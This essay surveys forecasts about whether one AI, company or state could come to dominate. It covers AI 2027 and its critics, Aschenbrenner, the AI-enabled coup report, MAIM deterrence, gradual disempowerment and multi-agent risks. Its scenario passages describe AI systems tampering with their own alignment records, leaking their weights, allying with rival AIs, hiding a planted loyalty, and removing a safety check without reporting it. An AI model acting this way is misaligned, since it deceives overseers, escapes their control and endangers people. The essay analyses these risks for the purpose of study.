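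With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a competitor two months behind is missing years of research. The same gap would hardly have mattered in 2025. The leader doesn't have to be especially far ahead or stop anyone else from working, as long as the intelligence explosion is fast. In the race ending, OpenBrain goes from an AI that can do the work of the best human coder to superintelligence in nine months, between March and December 2027.

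*AI 2027 Thoughts*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that speed. Its author expects this stage to take about three years, partly because automating some parts of research leaves the slower parts as bottlenecks. If that is right, a two-month lead matters much less, and a trailing company has more time to copy the leader's work. The scenario's authors do allow for a slower pace. According to the post, their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from three months to some time after 2100.

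Alexander's point about technological leaders is weaker than his point about speed. Most industries have a leader, but the leader often changes, and a company needs to be ahead at the right moment. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads from 2025 until it chooses to slow down.

### Doubts about the lone front-runner

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, researcher Max Harms calls the scenario really impressive and especially likes its emphasis on recursive self-improvement. But he thinks it is very wrong to picture one front-runner whose competitors are at least three months behind. He argues that OpenAI had lost its once clear lead and that it, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others were close competitors. He adds that using one invented company obscures the differences between them.

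Harms knew that AI 2027 predicts widening gaps as the leader's better AIs speed up its research, but he expected what he called slipstream effects to keep the others close. Researchers change employers, and contracts only partly stop them from taking ideas along. People talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. The scenario includes much of this too. OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and as late as May 2027 many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. But in the scenario, most of the benefit from these leaks goes to China.

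The AI 2027 team replied that its exercises don't lump the companies together, but conceded that over the previous six months the race had come to look closer than expected. It still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, arguing that OpenAI had faltered and that regression to the mean would give some company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. This reply is not very strong, because it assumes that a clear leader is the normal state of the industry, which Harms disputes, and because a couple of months is less than OpenBrain's initial lead.

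Harms objects more to the race than to its result. He discusses a superintelligent singleton formed from several AIs, and doubts that it would need a biological weapon to get rid of people.

Culp thinks the scenario is inconsistent. If a small lead becomes a huge gap, he asks, why is DeepCent still a serious competitor when Anthropic and DeepMind are nowhere to be seen? Another critic, SE Gyges, complains that the authors write OpenBrain's competitors out of the story.

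AI 2027 explains that DeepCent keeps up because it steals Agent-2 and has almost all of China's computing power to itself. The American companies other than OpenBrain divide about half of the world's computing power among them. When the president closes five of them in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gains 30 per cent of the world's total, an average of 6 per cent from each. DeepCent has 10 per cent, so its advantage over a typical trailing American company is plausible. AI 2027 explains less well why none of those companies merges with another, hires away OpenBrain's researchers or learns its secrets through personal contacts such as housemates.

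Culp gives three reasons to expect several strong American companies even in a fast takeoff. One is that knowledge spreads through released models, papers and people. Another is that elite researchers are scarce, and no company can quickly hire many more. This scarcity matters most before AIs automate research. By June 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain would lose only half its research speed if all its human researchers left.

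Culp's last reason is political. He thinks Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have enough influence to stop the government from favouring one company or combining them all. This challenges the slowdown ending, which depends entirely on the executives' cooperation. AI 2027 acknowledges in a note that the deal is politically and legally possible because the companies' leaders don't resist it. It explains that they want to keep their power and don't trust OpenBrain with safety, so they prefer a place inside the project. That could happen, but it is a guess about a handful of people, and a fast intelligence explosion doesn't make it any more certain. Culp himself is unsure how much a more crowded American field would change the final outcome.

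Other critics doubt that the United States would stay ahead. The host of AI Explained, a YouTube channel, thought AI 2027 underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that many people shared this doubt and promised to make its case in more detail. If the critics are right, the race could still end with two projects, but with the Chinese one in the lead.

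### How the forecast has fared

When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later put the figure at "more like 75%". In August 2026 they estimated 70 to 90 per cent, which means a year of the scenario takes about 13 to 17 months. The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates coding had been late 2029, and he now expected it sooner.

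This is a good result for a forecast that many readers had dismissed as far too fast. But all three figures measure how quickly AI has improved, not whether the race is narrowing. AI could have improved at 75 per cent of the predicted pace with one company in front or with six. Most of the predicted narrowing is also still to come. The trailing American companies become uncompetitive in July 2027, and in one of the two endings they lose their projects that November. China is due to start pooling its researchers earlier, in mid-2026, but a measure of pace can't confirm or refute that either.

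AI 2027 places every competitor at least three months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. At the start of 2026, however, the AI Futures Project itself saw a few companies competing for the lead and thought it reasonable to expect this to continue through 2027. This is evidence against the scenario's starting position, but weaker evidence against the idea that small leads grow, because the authors don't expect AI to speed up research dramatically until 2027.

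### A second scenario, with three close rivals

The AI Futures Project then published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which the race stays close. A participant in a research training programme wrote it, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the original scenario, were heavily involved in choosing what happens. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

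Competition pushes the companies to sell their best models early to raise money. While updating a hospital network's medication software in mid-2027, NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The model had identified the risk but not reported it. Public anger leads to stricter oversight, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 4 to 9 per cent. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build a model, Elara-3, that turns out to be aligned. Having three companies try different methods raises both the chance that one succeeds and the chance that one fails.

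When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment, but Agent-4 makes the results unclear by tampering with its own records. The president decides that Agent-4 is more likely misaligned than not and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

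America ends up with one dominant project here too, in the same month as in the slowdown ending. But the winner is Elaris, a different company that had started behind. It wins because its AI looks more trustworthy and because the government picks it. If the author is right about how a close race would go, the consolidation in the original forecast doesn't require a long lead, but it does depend heavily on what frightened officials do.

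The worldwide race doesn't narrow in the same way, because this Agent-4 fights back. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, and later leaks its own weights onto the internet. It then offers help to governments afraid of American domination. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits one of Elaris's data centres, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war.

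The AIs settle the crisis among themselves. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, DeepCent's AI, would probably lose a war against Elara-3. But Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, so those two can demand more than their strength would justify. DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter for the United States and its allies. A new AI, Consensus-1, enforces the agreement, and an American-led world government eventually rules the humans.

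The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the author made two main changes at once, to the number of close competitors and to Agent-4's willingness to resist. He also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found it a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. He also admitted that Agent-4 gave in too easily in the original slowdown ending.

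The author was surprised to finish so close to that ending. He had first tried to do without Consensus-1, and then to have it protect the interests of many nations, but he ran into problems both times. Since he took the idea from the earlier scenario, he couldn't tell whether he had found something real about competing AIs or had just failed to imagine an alternative.

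## Forecasts of one dominant company or state

In most of the scenarios described so far, people lose control of the AI that decides the outcome. Its owners might instead keep control and use it to dominate other people. The AI would then be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its owners want, and the danger would come from them. *AI 2027* touches on this in its slowdown ending, where a small committee controls the leading American AI. Other writers have treated a government, a company or a few conspirators as the decisive party from the start.

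### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He finds it absurd that a government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

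He thinks the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture. He doesn't expect soldiers to occupy the laboratories; the companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

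Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't develop superintelligence alone, because they can't protect their models from Chinese spies and competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down for safety. He adds that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without help from employees, because AIs would have taken over most of their work. He calls his main claim a prediction, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats such a project as one possible scenario and proposes seven features that would make it less dangerous.

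It is too early to judge the forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review of his predictions, finds the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about political coalitions. Washington and the AI companies have not moved steadily towards a merger. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while still using its model in military operations in Iran. The government was willing to put pressure on an AI company, as Aschenbrenner would expect, but the two sides ended up further apart.

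### Why he thinks the lead is decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

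Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead equals more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would at least match the coalition's. He thinks a few months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

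He believes the leader could even disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, millions of drones the size of mice could sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the lead would give the American project time for safety. If the project found signs that its next model might be misaligned, a six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. With only a two-month lead, the same pause would put it four months behind China, so he expects it would press on. He considers an early arms control treaty fanciful, because anyone who secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. Instead, he wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on its AI, and in return America would share the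 peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

This is rather like a pivotal act carried out by a state, which would then have to keep enforcing the limits. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a single American authority would ultimately control the most dangerous technology. It would not own everything, since he hopes for a coalition of democracies and a thriving private market afterwards.

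He doesn't treat an American victory as certain. China can build power plants much faster than the United States, and he thinks it could steal the important algorithms, or the finished model, unless security improves a great deal. He forecasts that one country will gain a decisive lead, but which one depends on what the companies and the government do.

### When the AI obeys and a few people take over

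Aschenbrenner trusts a government more than a chief executive because constitutions, courts and habits have restrained governments for centuries. He gives the example of generals refusing illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, explains why advanced AI could remove that restraint.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help. Soldiers have to follow the orders, officials have to keep the state running, and enough of the public has to put up with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make this help unnecessary:

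1. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to him personally. Nobody is then left to refuse an order.
2. The head of an AI company, or somebody else with access to training, gives its models a secret loyalty. The models pass their security tests, the army installs them in its robots, and they later act for the person who corrupted them.
3. A few people get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

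The second route relies on a kind of sleeper agent and could begin years before the coup. If AIs do most of the work of building their successors, a loyalty hidden in one generation could spread to later ones.

None of the three routes requires a misaligned AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Good alignment techniques could even help plotters, who need an AI that reliably obeys them. So Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and share access to their best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A single merged project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects would make that last safeguard harder to keep. Aschenbrenner fears that an obedient robot army would end any chance of a popular uprising in China, but he doesn't explain why American institutions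 would work as well once AIs have replaced human generals.

A successful coup doesn't rule out an AI takeover later. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter thought that a plotter would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because he would have to trust the AI with the whole operation and couldn't easily ask other people to monitor it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

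A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking or overthrowing anybody, by becoming much richer than everyone else. Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he called the work speculative and said his conclusions were "lightly held".

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. Davidson thinks AGI could change this. Once machines can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth itself speeds up. In his simplest model, each country's output follows

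*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is its starting output, *t* is time and *k* is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Say that *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow at 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and a lead of two to one has become six to one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

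Trade complicates the result. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone else traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow America. A country, or a group of allies, therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. (The share can't literally be eight times 25 per cent. But if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 per cent.)

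Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI tells German workers how to convert their factories to make robots, both the robots and the factories that will make more of them will be in Germany.

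The American government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks this would take a huge, well-coordinated effort. It could happen if a small group had already seized power at home, or if the United States and its allies, which together produce over half of world output, extended their current limits on chip exports to China. The argument therefore supports forecasts of a dominant bloc better than forecasts of a dominant country.

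A bloc also shares a problem with Bostrom's conspirators, since a majority of its members could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government to prevent a split.

He also considers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the rest of the solar system. He isn't sure, though, that a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of space.

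A single company would have a harder time. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories and machines than the rest of the world, which has physical capital worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month for nine months, it would have

*$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion*

Davidson thinks growth would probably be slower than that. He estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that he should have started from the stronger AI that exists after AI research has sped itself up, and that the company's chances were somewhat better than he had thought.

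How much copying happens depends partly on the speed of the intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that a small nation with a big enough head start, certainly years and perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else. Once AIs do all the research, no human employee knows the secrets and no human spy can get hired at the laboratory. This would remove some of the leaks that Davidson relies on, but AI companies would still have a reason to sell their products. The commenter also assumed that nobody attacks the small nation or imposes a very strong trade embargo on it. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

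### Rivals who would not wait

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that other countries would have strong reasons to intervene. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that the only state with superintelligence might gain complete dominance over its rivals and overturn the nuclear balance. They call this a strategic monopoly and compare the state's position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

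Forecasts differ on whether a state could become dominant. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that satellites could easily spot such a facility. They argue that the project would endanger China whether or not it kept control of its AI, so China would have reason to stop it even if the Americans had solved alignment.

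*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave the project exposed to hackers and spies.

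The difference from nuclear deterrence is mainly one of timing, which a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain. A nuclear first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, victory has to be worth 1,020. Double the damage and it has to be worth 2,020, so the threat of retaliation deters an attack. The paper's model of the AGI race has no such threat, because it assumes that a leader with an aligned AGI dominates everybody completely. Hendrycks and his co-authors bring deterrence back by moving it forward. China may be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence, but it can still hit the building where the Americans are training one.

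This is why they can accept the premise of a decisive advantage and still call their plan the Multipolar Strategy. Their argument depends heavily on that premise, since nobody would risk war with a nuclear power over a small lead in AI. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason rivals have to prevent it. A singleton appears in their forecast only as the outcome everyone is trying to block.

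But the threat has to be credible, and their historical examples give mixed support for that. They mention Bertrand Russell's idea of a first strike on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is a better precedent, but it was used against a much weaker country.

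A rival also has to notice in time and understand what it is seeing. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that compares several of these forecasts, includes a story in which other states discover a secret project, accept token concessions and wait too long. The post also mentions a real case in which two years passed before foreign governments carried out inspections, after a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. Two years would be far too long in a fast intelligence explosion.

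The same author estimated a two-thirds chance that the leading project would try for sole dominance. The author thought such an attempt would have only a one-quarter chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, compared with three-quarters for an attempt at a shared outcome. These estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar world, 25 per cent of a multipolar one and 58 per cent of catastrophe. They are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can expect a bid for dominance and still think a human winner unlikely.

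### Would better AI win a war?

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group both assume that sufficiently superior AI brings military dominance, a premise some international relations specialists doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes them in support of this premise.

One objection is that the outcome of a war depends on what a country is willing to do as well as on what it can do. The United States had vastly better technology than the Taliban and an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. The Gulf War is also a less helpful example than Aschenbrenner suggests. The coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army in 100 hours, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, because removing him would have meant a different and much longer war.

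Aschenbrenner could reply that governments fight limited wars because soldiers die and voters object, and that AI-controlled drones would greatly reduce both problems. He also has in mind a state that can disarm its rivals almost without casualties, so it might get its way by threatening them. This is a reasonable answer to the example of Afghanistan, but the winner would still have to govern a hostile population unless it only dictated a few terms, as it would under Aschenbrenner's deal with China.

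Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for him, because Iraq had none in 1991. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The paper also cites analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and sceptics who point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production.

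Aschenbrenner supports his case for missile defence with Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. But about three got through, and the defence would have failed if those had carried nuclear warheads. A state that wants to disarm a nuclear power has to be nearly perfect on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real arsenal.

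Superintelligence might eventually let a state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that a truly effective missile defence would let a nuclear state strike first without fear of retaliation, even if the strike didn't destroy all of the enemy's weapons. But they add that a leading power that expected its rivals to build such a defence might attack before they finished it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that as AI makes submarines and missiles easier to find, every nuclear power has to allow for the chance of losing its deterrent, and has less time to decide what to do in a crisis.

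Fearon could be right that nobody can safely disarm a nuclear power, and governments could still act as if somebody were about to. Whether it can be done is crucial to forecasting who ends up ruling the world, but the risk of war may rise simply because frightened leaders believe it can.

### Talk of winning in 2026

Some leaders speak as though AI development will have a winner. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else and would stay ahead. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote both men as examples of an American belief in a race. They reply that at most one side can win, that it may not be the United States, and that the winner may be the AI. They don't think China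 is yet determined to race to superintelligence. A slogan is also weak evidence of a strategy, and "winning" could mean selling the most chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more specific in early 2025. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and only the United States and its allies would have the best models. He thought this temporary lead might become durable because AI helps to make better AI. His emphasis was different in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), where, according to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Those proposals require rivals to work together, but they aren't a forecast that no company or state will dominate.

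Segal calls the AI world of 2026 bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. He thinks self-improving AI could stop countries such as India and Japan, which hope for a multipolar world, from ever catching up. He also thinks the most powerful party could be a company rather than a state. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-military AI research in 2025. He warns that if companies reach superintelligence first, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

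## The case that many systems matter more than one

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and the AI 2027 team all describe a contest that somebody could win, though they disagree about who that might be. Other researchers think AI could ruin humanity's future even if nobody wins. Harm could build up across an economy without any single AI seizing power. AI systems that behave well alone could fail when they interact. The first general intelligence might also be a network of lesser AIs. These researchers complain that takeover by one system has had most of the field's attention, though they don't generally call it unlikely.

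### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) introduced terms for this complaint. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

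The trigger may be modest. Suppose a country's banks could once survive losing 10 per cent of their assets, but years of AI-assisted fraud, cyberattacks and falling public trust have lowered that limit to 2 per cent. A loss of 3 per cent, which the banks would once have survived, would now bring them down. Kasirzadeh's own scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which makes the others worse.

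Researchers usually classify these problems as "ethical" or "social" risks and treat existential risk as a separate subject. Kasirzadeh thinks ethical and social risks can grow into existential ones. She says the decisive hypothesis leaves out this route to catastrophe, though she doesn't reject the hypothesis itself.

Her distinction differs slightly from the one between one system and many. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Tuesday story, many AIs cause a decisive catastrophe together. Bostrom's world republic would be a singleton that formed slowly, through treaties. But an accumulative catastrophe doesn't require any system to be ahead of the others, so a safety plan aimed at the leading system could miss it.

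### The production web

Andrew Critch's post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single AI or person is to blame. He called the central one the production web.

The scenario begins with a published algorithm that several competing companies turn into "management assistant" software. The software analyzes a business's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and it soon replaces many managers, including some chief executives. Businesses that don't automate fall behind.

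Critch doesn't put numbers on this pressure, but a small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose two companies start at the same size. The automated one grows by 20 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent. After 20 years they have grown by factors of

*1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.3* and *1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7*

so the automated company has about 94 per cent of their combined business. It has not attacked anybody, and its customers are probably pleased with it.

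In the story, automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until together they can operate without outside input. Their human workers retire on generous terms, and goods become very cheap. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to their own digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Regulators struggle to prove any harm, since competition law mainly concerns whether consumers are better off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the software is serving people or only placating them.

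By the time everybody is sure something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out regardless of which agent carries out which step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front leads, and someone else could do it just as well.

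The main difference from the takeover stories is that shutting down one actor would not stop the production web. If a government closed the largest company, its customers would go to the second largest. Sable's story, by contrast, would have ended if Galvanic had shut Sable down on the first night. Critch explicitly left unipolar scenarios out of the post, so it gives no estimate of how likely they are.

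The production web is partly an ordinary alignment failure repeated many times, in which the companies' software pursues whatever its training happened to reward. If the software did what the shareholders wanted, they could tell it to leave the farmland alone. But in a competitive market, a shareholder who gave that order might lose the business to a company whose owners didn't.

### Gradual disempowerment

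*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a general argument that doesn't require AIs to disobey anyone. It starts by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting companies. But the systems also depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why the systems serve human interests, and that people rarely notice it because they have never seen a society without it.

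Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for money, and because their own work gives them money to spend. If AIs do the work, consumers lose the wages they spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions will probably lose business to competitors that don't.

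Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, most of which serves AIs. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages early on would not prove that people were safe.

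States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies' profits to one funded by oil. Such "rentier" states have less need to listen to their people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had a similar worry about automated armies and bureaucracies, but in their report somebody uses the machines to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think a state could stop serving its citizens even if nobody plots to seize power. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AIs to write the laws and explain what they mean.

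Their account of culture is the most speculative of the three. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit no longer applies. They give a small real example, "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get another company's model to behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

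Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these three systems to keep another in check can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate economic problem. But citizens who used to fund the state would now live on its payments, so the state would gain power over them just as it needed them less.

They present all this as an alternative to abrupt takeover, which they say has motivated most work on existential risk from AI. They don't argue that a takeover is improbable, but they insist that preventing one isn't enough, because each AI could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from human interests. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this drift. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of such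 dangers, also lists gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. It mostly proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which is very different from testing a model before release.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe ends in a collapse, whereas in gradual disempowerment people may lose their last real influence while the economy is growing at a record rate and crime is low. That makes gradual disempowerment harder to notice and to forecast, since most of the early evidence for it would look like progress.

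### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička criticises the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group as sociologically implausible. He points out that their feedback loops only reinforce the danger. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although the history of technology is full of strikes, political movements and sudden reversals. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, he argues that a new technology opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

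People's expectations of AI could matter as much as what it does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated surveillance could eventually stop protests before they start. This answer is reasonable for the late stages of their scenario but weaker for the early ones, when companies still need their workers and a strike can still shut a factory. Jedlička is right that they need to say more about those years, though he doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Conflict could also make things worse, since a frightened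 government might automate its police faster.

### Failures between systems

The argument so far concerns whole societies over many years. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, look at something closer to hand. Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, even though the systems will increasingly deal with each other. Hammond and colleagues sort the resulting failures into three types:

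1. Miscoordination: the AIs share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
2. Conflict: the AIs have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
3. Collusion: the AIs cooperate when people want them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained two versions of GPT-3.5 to make driving decisions. One learnt the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learnt the Indian rule of moving left. A third model looked at each road scene and described it to both drivers. The unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5 per cent), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent).

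Each specialised model had learnt a rule that works in its own country, and could have passed a driving test there. The fault appears only when the two models share a road. But the experiment is small, it uses an old model, and the researchers deliberately taught the two models conflicting rules. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating.

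They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which more capable AIs might make worse. An AI can be perfectly loyal to its user and still fight another AI equally loyal to someone else. In one benchmark they cite, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best models sustained the resource only 54 per cent of the time.

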